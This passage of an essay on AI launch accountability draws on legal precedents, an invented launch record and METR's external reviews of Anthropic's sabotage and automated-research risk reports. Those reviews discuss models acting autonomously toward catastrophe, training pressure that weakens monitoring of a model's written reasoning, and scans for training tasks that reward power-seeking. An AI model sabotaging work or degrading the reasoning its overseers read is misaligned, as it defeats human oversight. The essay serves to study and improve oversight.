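A checklist is good at exposing omissions, because a reader who might not notice that a paper never mentions refusals will notice an empty box for them. A box for how long each respondent had used the model would have improved Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

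Some qualitative researchers object that journals treat a completed checklist as proof of quality. In the BMJ in 2001, before COREQ existed, Rosaline Barbour argued that "technical fixes", such as having several people code the same interview, do not make a study rigorous unless they suit its purpose. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used way of finding themes in interviews, add that some common checklist items are based on one kind of research. Researchers using COREQ report how many people coded the data, for example, but a researcher who regards interpretation as her own contribution may have good reasons to code alone. *Evaluating Qualitative Research* (2014) distinguishes six schools of thought on how to judge such work, so no single list is likely to satisfy them all.

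This objection has less force for launch decisions, because a company makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and needs records that people can compare. But Barbour's warning still applies to the wording of the items. Someone filling in the record can simply tick "Did testers have adequate time?" but has to answer "How many hours did each tester spend, and on which version?" with details that others can check.

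### Why the reasons must date from the decision

A company that fills in the record a month after the launch could mislead readers even if every field is honest, because by then it knows what happened and which criticisms it has to answer. US courts have dealt with this problem in government agencies since the 1940s.

*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1943, concerned managers of a utility company who had bought 12,407 of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC approved a plan that denied them the profit by returning only what they had paid plus 4% interest, while other holders of the same kind of share would receive stock in the new company. The SEC said it was applying rules that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

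The US Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such rule. The SEC then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order. The Court accepted that the SEC might have had the power to act on that basis, but the SEC had not done so, and the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the SEC had relied on. The case went back to the SEC, which rewrote its reasons and reached the same result. The Court upheld the new order in 1947, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*.

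Over those four years, the SEC had to change its position. It had attributed the rule to the courts, and it now had to defend the rule as its own policy, which gave critics a different justification to challenge. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in 1943, had thought the Court was only making the SEC use more words, and he feared that demands for detailed findings would trap agencies in a "quagmire of minutiae".

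A more recent case shows the rule more clearly. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended a programme that gave some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. The only reason she gave was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision with several policy reasons that Duke had not mentioned. The US Supreme Court majority refused to consider those reasons in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020).

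The US Supreme Court held that an agency may explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but may not attach new reasons to an old decision. Otherwise its critics would have to chase "a moving target", and the public could not tell whether a reason was genuine or merely convenient in court. The government argued that making a new decision would be a useless formality.

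The Court also faulted Duke for ignoring the alternative of keeping the protection from deportation and ending only the benefits that came with it. The government replied that it was reasonable to treat the two as linked. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "perhaps" it was, but that a good reason for rejecting an option does not show that anyone considered it. A launch record therefore needs a field for alternatives, completed before the launch.

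Dated documents also help outsiders test whether a stated reason is the real one. In February and March 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The government said it could not trust the company to keep its models sound. But days before the first action, the Secretary of War had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and immediately after that action his department was still pursuing a contract with the company. The court concluded that the government had been punishing criticism, and ruled for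 Anthropic on most of its claims.

The *Chenery* rule binds federal agencies, not companies, and an appeals court quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* doubted whether it covers pure questions of what a statute means. But it clearly covers decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and a company's decision to launch is also discretionary. If the company finds a good reason only after the launch, outsiders learn that this launch was defensible. They still don't learn whether the company decides well, which matters because it will make its next decision the same way.

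People forget details, and IAASA notes that documentation auditors prepare after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation they prepare during it. A developer should therefore finish and lock its record before the launch. It can add to the record later if it dates each addition and leaves the original text unchanged.

### A worked launch record

In this invented example, a developer wants to replace version 7.1 of its AI assistant with version 7.2. The tests look good, but three of the four testers are uneasy. Maria Quint, who runs the assistant, completes this record on 9 March, before anyone announces the decision. Codes such as T4 stand for links to full transcripts.

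| Field | Entry | Check it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Question and standard | Should 7.2 replace 7.1 for all users? Standard set on 22 February, before testing: 7.2 waits if it makes users more likely than 7.1 does to act on a harmful mistake. | Process |
| Who judged | Osei, Lind, Farah and Petrov each used the launch version of 7.2 for six hours and reported before seeing any scores. Osei helped to train it. Quint decided, and her bonus depends partly on user growth. Hart, from another team, reviewed this record. | Process |
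| Evidence for | 7.2 answered 91% of 2,000 factual questions correctly; 7.1 answered 88%. Users preferred 7.2's answer in 56% of comparisons. It passed every safety test. | Reasoning |
| Evidence against | Osei, Lind and Farah each wrote that 7.2 sounds too sure of itself. In seven conversations it gave a wrong dose, deadline or tax rule with no sign of doubt (T4, T9, T17, T23, T38, T41, T52). We put the same questions to 7.1. It also got them wrong, but expressed doubt in five. | Reasoning |
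| Cases that don't fit | In six other conversations 7.2 was wrong but expressed doubt (T6, T12, T20, T33, T47, T58). In five of these, the user had asked whether it was sure. Petrov, who mostly tested coding, saw no problem. | Reasoning |
| Alternatives | (a) Launch to everyone. (b) Launch to everyone with an instruction to express doubt, which worked in only three of the seven conversations. (c) Launch to coding customers only. (d) Launch to nobody yet. | Process, reasoning |
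| Closest earlier decision | We launched 6.8 in October although one tester found it curt. That complaint was only about manner. This one involves mistakes that users might act on. | Consistency |
| Decision and decisive reason | (c). The accuracy test marks a wrong answer the same whether or not the model expresses doubt, so the gain of three points does not answer the testers' worry. Someone who gets a wrong dose with no sign of doubt has no cue to check it. Coding customers run the code and usually find mistakes quickly. | Reasoning |
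| Remaining doubt | Petrov would choose (a), because 7.2 makes fewer mistakes overall, and may be right. Seven conversations is a small number, all were in English, and we don't know whether users notice when the assistant expresses doubt. | Reasoning |
| What would change the decision | Both versions will answer 300 new questions about health, law and money. Readers who don't know which version they are reading will count the wrong answers given without doubt. If 7.2 gives no more of these than 7.1, everyone gets it. We think it likely (55–80%) that 7.2 will give more. | Outcome |
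| Review date | 30 March, or at once if a coding customer reports serious harm from a mistake that 7.2 stated as fact. Quint is responsible. | Outcome |

The record gives an outsider enough material to argue with Quint, as Petrov's objection shows. Out of 100 factual questions, version 7.1 gets 12 wrong and version 7.2 gets 9 wrong. In the conversations, version 7.1 expressed no doubt in two of its seven wrong answers, and version 7.2 expressed none in seven of its thirteen. At those rates, 7.1 would make about 3.4 unhedged mistakes per 100 questions and 7.2 would make about 4.8. On these figures, 7.2 is worse in the way the testers feared, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

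But the comparison is unfair to 7.2. The testers picked those seven conversations because 7.2 did badly in them, and nobody put the other six questions to 7.1. If 7.1 had got all six wrong and expressed doubt in only three, its figure would rise to 4.6, almost level with 7.2's. So Quint's evidence is weaker than it first looks. The test with 300 new questions would settle the matter, because nobody will have chosen them to show 7.2 at its worst. A reader can work this out only because the record states which conversations the team repeated on 7.1.

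Two of the fields could easily have been useless:

| Field | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive reason | After carefully weighing all the evidence, leadership concluded that a phased launch struck the right balance between safety and benefit to users. | The accuracy test marks a wrong answer the same whether or not the model expresses doubt, so the gain of three points does not answer the testers' worry. |
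| What would change the decision | We will continue to monitor feedback and take appropriate action. | If 7.2 gives no more wrong answers without doubt than 7.1 on 300 new questions, everyone gets it. |

The bad versions may well be true, but they would fit any launch by any company, and no later event could prove them wrong. People who fear blame tend to write like this. Auditors have the same problem despite their rules. In June 2026, the FRC (2026) revised three standards to make auditors' published reports shorter and clearer, after many had filled up with boilerplate.

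### What the record costs

The testers' 24 hours with the model don't count as a cost of the record, since the company would have spent them anyway. A rough guess at the additional work is:

- 2 hours for the four testers to write their reports
- 3 hours to repeat conversations on 7.1 and try out the instruction to express doubt
- 4 hours to look for cases that don't fit
- 3 hours to draft the record and link the transcripts
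- 1 hour for Quint to write her reasons
- 2 hours for Hart to read the record and ask questions
- 2 hours for the review on 30 March, leaving aside the new test

That makes 17 hours, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. A company that launched five major updates a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would spend about 85 hours, or a little over two working weeks for one person. That is little work compared with training a model, but much of it falls on a few experienced people in the busiest days before a launch. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) warns auditors that too much documentation can take time away from work that would improve the audit more.

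An AI model could do some of this work, such as finding transcripts, checking the links and searching for cases that don't fit. It should not draft the decisive reason. Readers need to know what persuaded Quint, and a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any launch, whether or not it reflects Quint's reasoning.

Most decisions don't need the full record. The FRC suggests that auditors consider how complex and important a judgment is, how much experience they have with similar ones, and whether there is a direct precedent. For a developer, the full record makes sense when a launch would be hard to reverse, when the model can do something earlier models could not, or when the test results conflict with the testers' views. A small fix to an existing model needs only a short record of the question, the decision, the reason, a name and a date, which takes about ten minutes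 to write.

The company should decide in advance what triggers a full record. Otherwise, a manager in a hurry can classify her own launch as routine to avoid writing one. One simple trigger is a written objection from any tester. This trigger should also apply when the company delays or cancels a launch, because those decisions can be mistaken too.

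## Review by outsiders: access, questions and findings

In the invented launch, Hart read Quint's record and asked questions about it. But Hart works for the same company and may want the launch to succeed. An outsider has less reason to be lenient, but she knows less because she has not spent six hours with version 7.2. If she made the decision again, the company would get a less informed second opinion. She can do more by checking whether Quint's reasons are sound, and both qualitative researchers and English judges have worked out ways to do that.

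### Checking a judgment without remaking it

In *Auditing Quality of Research in Social Sciences* (2008), Sanne Akkerman and colleagues turned Halpern's idea of an audit trail into a procedure. The auditor checks the researcher's decisions about collecting and analysing data against three criteria. A decision is visible if the researcher has recorded it, comprehensible if she has given reasons that the auditor can follow, and acceptable if it meets the standards of the field.

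Suppose a researcher interviewed twenty nurses but used only sixteen of the interviews. If her paper mentions only the sixteen, the decision to drop four is invisible to an auditor. If her notes say that she dropped four but don't say why, the decision is visible but not comprehensible. If she explains that those four nurses contradicted her main theme, the auditor can understand the decision but should reject it.

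Before the audit begins, the auditor and the researcher agree on its purpose, and the auditor checks that the file contains enough to audit. The researcher can respond to a first assessment before the auditor writes the final report. The auditor does not reanalyse the interviews to see whether she would have found the same themes.

Whether a decision is acceptable depends on whose standards are applied. English courts have had to decide this in medical negligence cases, because judges are not doctors and doctors often disagree. In 1954, doctors at Friern Hospital in London gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a drug to relax his muscles, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors routinely used the drug, while others thought its dangers outweighed the small risk of a fracture. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor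 is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

Under that test alone, a hospital could win by finding a few respectable experts who would have done the same. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a condition. Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old, was in hospital with croup when he twice had severe trouble breathing. A nurse called a senior doctor each time, but no doctor came. Patrick's breathing then failed and his heart stopped, which left him with severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that a doctor should have come. But the senior doctor said her absence had made no difference, because she would not have put a tube into his windpipe, the only step that could have prevented the damage. Five experts thought any competent doctor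 would have used the tube, and three disagreed.

The House of Lords held that experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In rare cases, a judge may reject a professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. Patrick's family still lost, because the court could follow the three experts' reasoning that he had recovered quickly from both attacks and that a tube carries risks for a small child.

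Under *Bolam*, a reviewer of AI launches could not condemn a developer merely because she would have been more cautious. But *Bolam* alone would give the public little protection, since there are only a few leading developers and they all face similar pressure to launch. If several of them would have released GPT-4o because of its good A/B results, OpenAI would have passed. OpenAI would have had much more trouble with *Bolitho*, because the A/B results did not answer the testers' worry.

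In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* that doctors must tell a patient about any risk that a reasonable person in her position would think significant, even if other doctors usually wouldn't mention it. The medical profession therefore no longer decides which risks patients should hear about. Similarly, a reviewer with technical expertise can judge whether a developer has estimated a risk soundly, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to decide whether the public should bear it.

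### How METR questioned Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk and described its procedure in unusual detail. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full report, with the planned redactions marked. It also shared a draft review by one of its own teams, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule that Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could question staff in a shared Slack channel.

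METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR could not check for itself. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that METR had received all the information researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

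Anthropic changed one of its answers after METR asked for details. It had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After looking further, it found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because people monitor a model partly by reading its reasoning, and training can make that reasoning less reliable.

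METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them privately, but it managed to interview only one. That person's account broadly matched the checklist. A single interview is weak protection against a false answer, and METR had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust. For example, it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computation had gone into its newer models. METR did not think its methods would hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

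METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. After receiving this and other new information about the scan, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

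In another reply, Anthropic disclosed that one of its tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the company's other experiments. A good reviewer should reason like this, because an error is evidence about how carefully the developer works, whether or not it favours the developer.

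When a developer answers a reviewer's question privately, other people can't judge the answer for themselves. METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and it dropped its objection after Anthropic explained. The published review doesn't include the explanation, so readers know only that it satisfied METR.

### Rating each claim

METR divides a report into its main claims and usually rates each one for adequacy of information, analytical rigour and agreement. Adequacy of information covers whether the developer has presented its evidence clearly and whether it could easily have supplied more. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is frank about how strong the evidence is. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

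METR's ratings for information and rigour are close to what Akkerman's auditor does. METR goes further when it rates its own agreement, because it then partly remakes the judgment, but readers can tell that rating from the others.

A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. A critical issue would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of these reviews. The table counts its ratings for each claim. The May 2026 review covers Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

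| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
| Days from first documents to finished review | 69 | 21 | 52 |
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Claims with a significant issue of rigour | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Claims with a significant issue of information | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| METR agreed | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| METR mostly agreed | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| METR was uncertain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

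The rise from 3 claims with problems of rigour to 8 does not show that Anthropic's reasoning got worse, because only the October ratings cover a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to METR's criticism. An earlier draft of the October review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The March ratings cover the report as METR first received it. Anthropic's revisions then removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues.

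If a reviewer publishes only her verdict on the final version, readers can't see how much she had to correct. METR avoided this in 2026 by publishing two versions of each review, one of the original report and one that accounted for Anthropic's changes. It recommends the first. The May column in the table comes from the second version, in which METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its miscount of the staff survey.

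METR finished each review after the public was already using the model. The reviews could expose weak reasoning and improve the next report, but they came too late to affect the launch.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In the May review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research in any field was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and AI research could serve as an early warning for other fields.

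METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close, but Anthropic had based that claim mainly on the flawed survey of 16 staff. The survey asked what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffolding. The report also left out the word "modest", which made the reassuring result sound slightly stronger than it was.

METR thought that AI research would probably provide an early warning, but Anthropic had not explicitly argued for this. Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several sciences. METR also pointed out that a model can be dangerous before it automates everything. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to make the risk low.

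Anthropic's private answers helped, but METR still relied on outside evidence, including evidence from months of public use that Anthropic could not have had when it released Opus 4.6 in February. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that the conclusion was right, but not that Anthropic had adequate grounds for it at the time. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court would have sent a government agency back to write better reasons, whereas METR could only publish its criticism and recommend better surveys.

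METR's scale also understates the problem. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if it hadn't received enough. It rated them as significant because it already believed the conclusion, so the rating depended partly on facts not in Anthropic's report. It would be clearer to rate the reasoning on the developer's stated evidence alone, and use other evidence only when rating agreement with the conclusion.

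### Redactions and omissions

A company can have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret, so the reviewer needs to read the hidden text and judge whether hiding it was fair. METR considers what kind of information the company removed, whether the stated reason is accurate, whether the company's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing, and whether the hidden text is relevant to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

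The version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report that METR reviewed in March had five redactions. METR thought all five were reasonable, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR also corrected the label on one of the four passages Anthropic had marked as intellectual property, because it was only commercially sensitive. In October 2025, METR had asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how its models differed, and Anthropic added a summary to the public report.

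This procedure covers only text that the company wrote and then redacted. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it gave in private correspondence, which had never been in the report. The section on automated research had no redactions for METR to assess in May, although it relied heavily on unpublished evidence. A company could therefore look open by leaving sensitive material out from the start. A reviewer could catch this by listing the private facts that changed her mind and asking the company to publish each one or explain why not.

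Redaction mattered much more in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

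METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment much as they would otherwise have relied on Anthropic's. METR has less reason to favour a reassuring answer, but readers can't check its reasoning on the most important points.

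METR used this access to review part of Anthropic's August risk report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Who can stop a review

METR depends on AI companies mainly for access to their models, which they also let it use for free. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it could lose that access if it offended the companies.

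In the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR described this as a feature of the pilot and wanted the company to have only the right to redact sensitive information. The October 2025 review mentions a check for confidential information but no veto. Anthropic made no redactions in October or May, and in March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model.

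Anthropic let critical reviews appear, which counts in its favour, but a veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This was a useful safeguard because outsiders could have asked why if an announced review had never appeared.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the whole industry. No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement. But any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing until it approved the use of its private information.

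If five companies had joined and one had left after reading an alarming private report, the public report would have covered only the other four, and readers could not have known that one was missing. Publishing a list of participants at the start would fix this with little effort, though some companies might then refuse to join.

METR acknowledged these limits, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. Omitting any one such claim is sensible, but if a reviewer applies a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, the report will make the company look better than the evidence warrants.

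### Anthropic's rules for choosing a reviewer

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets out who may review the company's risk reports. Reviewers must know a lot about tests for dangerous capabilities, especially how such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies should not do the job. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those individuals may not have a family member, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewer but needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board.

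These rules would give a reviewer more freedom than METR had in the spring. She would receive the whole report except what Anthropic had to withhold for legal reasons. She could publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic had treated her.

The rules are weaker on when a review has to happen. Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside reviews, but it requires one only if a report has significant redactions and also covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition, so its own judgment helps determine whether an outside review is required. METR's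 disagreement about the early warning threshold suggests such decisions can be close. The Trust can also request a review. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object if the public version leaves out too much.

The review also comes late, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and sent it to the board and the Trust. The outside reviewer receives it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks her to publish her comments within 30 days. Only one of METR's three reviews of Opus models took less than 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust see the report, which would at least let them read the criticism before they respond.

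Under a separate rule, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check covers only process. The third party could establish that the right people approved a risk report and that Anthropic published it on time, but would have no duty to consider whether a survey of 16 staff supported the report's conclusion. A process check needs less technical expertise and leaves less room for argument, so Anthropic can reasonably keep it separate. But a finding that Anthropic followed its procedures would not mean the third party agrees that the models are safe.

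Anthropic has also asked its own model, Mythos 5, to review its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and included its review in the August risk report. A model can read far more than a small team of people can, and may well find mistakes. But Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so its review cannot count as independent.

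### What outsiders can do with public evidence

Reviewers who use only published material don't depend on a company for access, and no company can veto their work. In September 2026, a group of outside researchers used such material to examine Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

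The group agreed that this was probably right, but found that the decision depended heavily on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The group also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model's abilities. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours for using tools and a limit of one million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes).

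The group estimated that the people had received two to ten times more resources than the model. It priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. A specialist who used the full time would cost $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times as much as the tokens, excluding the cost of computers. These figures suggest a larger gap than the group estimated, and anyone can find the discrepancy because the group published them. The group could not tell whether a larger budget would have changed the model's result without more information from Anthropic.

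The staff survey about Opus 4.6 shows the same limit. Anyone could read the five alarming first answers in the system card, but only METR's private correspondence with Anthropic revealed the missing answer.

The September group was most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although the company had given outsiders a near-final version of the model for some other risks. The group wanted a reviewer to see all the private data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. It cited a review of a recent Anthropic risk report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an example to follow.

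### Proposals for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such reviews into a profession. An auditor would use private information to check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet agreed standards. Miles Brundage used to lead policy work at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. Several of his co-authors work at METR and other organisations that already test AI models, so they have both relevant experience and a stake in the proposal.

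The proposal has four assurance levels, which tell readers how much to trust an audit. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Fortune (2026) compares this to the limited outside testing that companies already allow. At the next level, she sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At the highest, she could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They want every leading developer to reach the lowest level and the most advanced developers to aim for the next one soon.

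On that scale, METR's reviews of the Opus models seem closest to the lowest level, because they depended so heavily on Anthropic's answers. Its eleven weeks inside the company look more like the next level up.

Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors harder to influence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not put undue pressure on the auditors to change their conclusions. A few members of the audit team could read very sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public might see only a summary or a redacted version of the report, but the company's board and, in some cases,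 a regulator would receive the whole report.

The proposal cannot supply the standards that auditors would apply. In *Bolitho*, the experts could draw on a long history of treating children with croup. Nobody has comparable experience of deciding whether to release an AI model that might automate research, and experts still disagree about what counts as good evidence. Until experts agree on more, auditors will have to do what METR did and explain why each argument succeeds or fails. That takes longer than checking a company against a list, and it requires people who could have made the original judgment.

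Audits of AI models also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, METR's May review, completed on 27 April, covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Its conclusion did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already given to selected partners earlier in April.

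## Comparing a decision with earlier ones

A reviewer who reads a single launch record can judge whether the reasons support the decision, but not whether the company would have decided the same way last year or for a product that earned more money. Suppose Quint's company had launched an equally overconfident version to everyone in the autumn. Her reasons for holding back 7.2 might still be good, but she would have to explain what had changed. To check for consistency, outsiders need a collection of earlier decisions and the reasons for them. British broadcasting has built up such a collection for impartiality, a standard that nobody can measure.

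### Impartiality without a stopwatch

UK law requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with "due impartiality". *Section Five* of the Broadcasting Code, written by the communications regulator Ofcom, defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters need not give every view equal time. The impartiality required depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, the audience's likely expectations, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach.

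*Section 2* of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines defines due impartiality in nearly the same way. Before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the BBC told its staff that they could not achieve impartiality with a mathematical formula or a stopwatch, as Prosser (2016) reports in *BBC issues editorial guidelines for EU referendum*. Daily programmes normally had to aim for a "broad balance" across each week of the campaign.

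A quota of minutes would be easier to check, but a broadcaster could meet it by inviting a weak opponent and talking over him. On major controversies, Ofcom's Code instead requires "an appropriately wide range of significant views", but this flexible wording gives a producer very little guidance on what to include in a particular programme. She can learn more by asking a senior colleague beforehand and by reading rulings on similar programmes.

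### Asking before the broadcast

BBC guidelines list "mandatory referrals", which are decisions that an editor may not take alone and must refer to someone else in advance. For example, an editor who wants to show a one-off documentary or drama that takes a single view of a controversial subject must first refer it to the Chief Adviser Politics.

According to the BBC's *Section 1*, an editor who wants to depart from the Guidelines altogether needs a very strong justification and the agreement of a divisional director, and the Director of Editorial Policy and Standards must also be consulted. Staff who deliberately commit a serious breach without referring it may face disciplinary action.

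Referral helps consistency because the same few people see the difficult cases from across the organisation and can remember what they advised last time. But outsiders can't inspect an adviser's memory, and the organisation loses it when she leaves. An AI developer could copy the referral rule by listing the launches that a product manager may not approve alone, and it should also keep the adviser's written answers.

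### How a complaint becomes a ruling

People normally complain about a BBC programme to the BBC before going to Ofcom, but they can take complaints about other broadcasters straight to Ofcom. If Ofcom decides that a complaint raises an issue worth investigating, it asks the broadcaster for comments, sends it a preliminary view, considers its reply and publishes a decision. The decision describes the programme, often with long quotations, and sets out the rule, the broadcaster's defence and Ofcom's reasons, so readers can disagree with Ofcom without having seen the programme.

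The broadcaster can also challenge the decision in court. In February 2024 GB News let Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answer audience questions for an hour with little opposition, and Ofcom later fined it £100,000. GB News said it had planned similar programmes with other party leaders, but that Labour paused its participation when Ofcom announced its investigation. The High Court upheld the fine on 4 December 2026 (RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). The judge said the channel should have made other arrangements, but "there was no plan B." GB News is considering an appeal.

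### Three interviews on GB News

In June 2023 Martin Daubney, a former Brexit Party politician standing in as a GB News presenter, interviewed Richard Tice, the leader of Reform UK, about migrants crossing the Channel in small boats. In September, in the same Friday evening slot, Lee Anderson, then deputy chairman of the Conservative Party, interviewed the Conservative Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, about immigration. Each presenter shared his guest's politics. Ofcom found that the Tice programme broke the rules but declined to investigate the Braverman programme. It announced both decisions on the same day in its *Update on GB News impartiality cases* (2023).

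Ofcom's *Martin Daubney (standing in for Laurence Fox)* (2023) explains the breach. Daubney asked once for "a bit of balance" and suggested that lawyers and France would block Tice's plans. Tice dismissed this, and Daubney then helped him explain his legal argument. Daubney mentioned opponents mostly to mock them, and the viewers whose messages he read out agreed with him. GB News admitted the breach and apologised.

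Ofcom's *Lee Anderson's Real World* (2023) found much more opposition. The programme interrupted the five-and-a-half-minute interview with critical statements, including one from the UN's refugee agency and one from Labour calling Braverman's claims "fictional garbage". Anderson then discussed the interview for about eight minutes with two guests, a former political editor of the Sunday Mirror and a former adviser to the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn. Both guests criticised Braverman's position and argued for safer routes for refugees.

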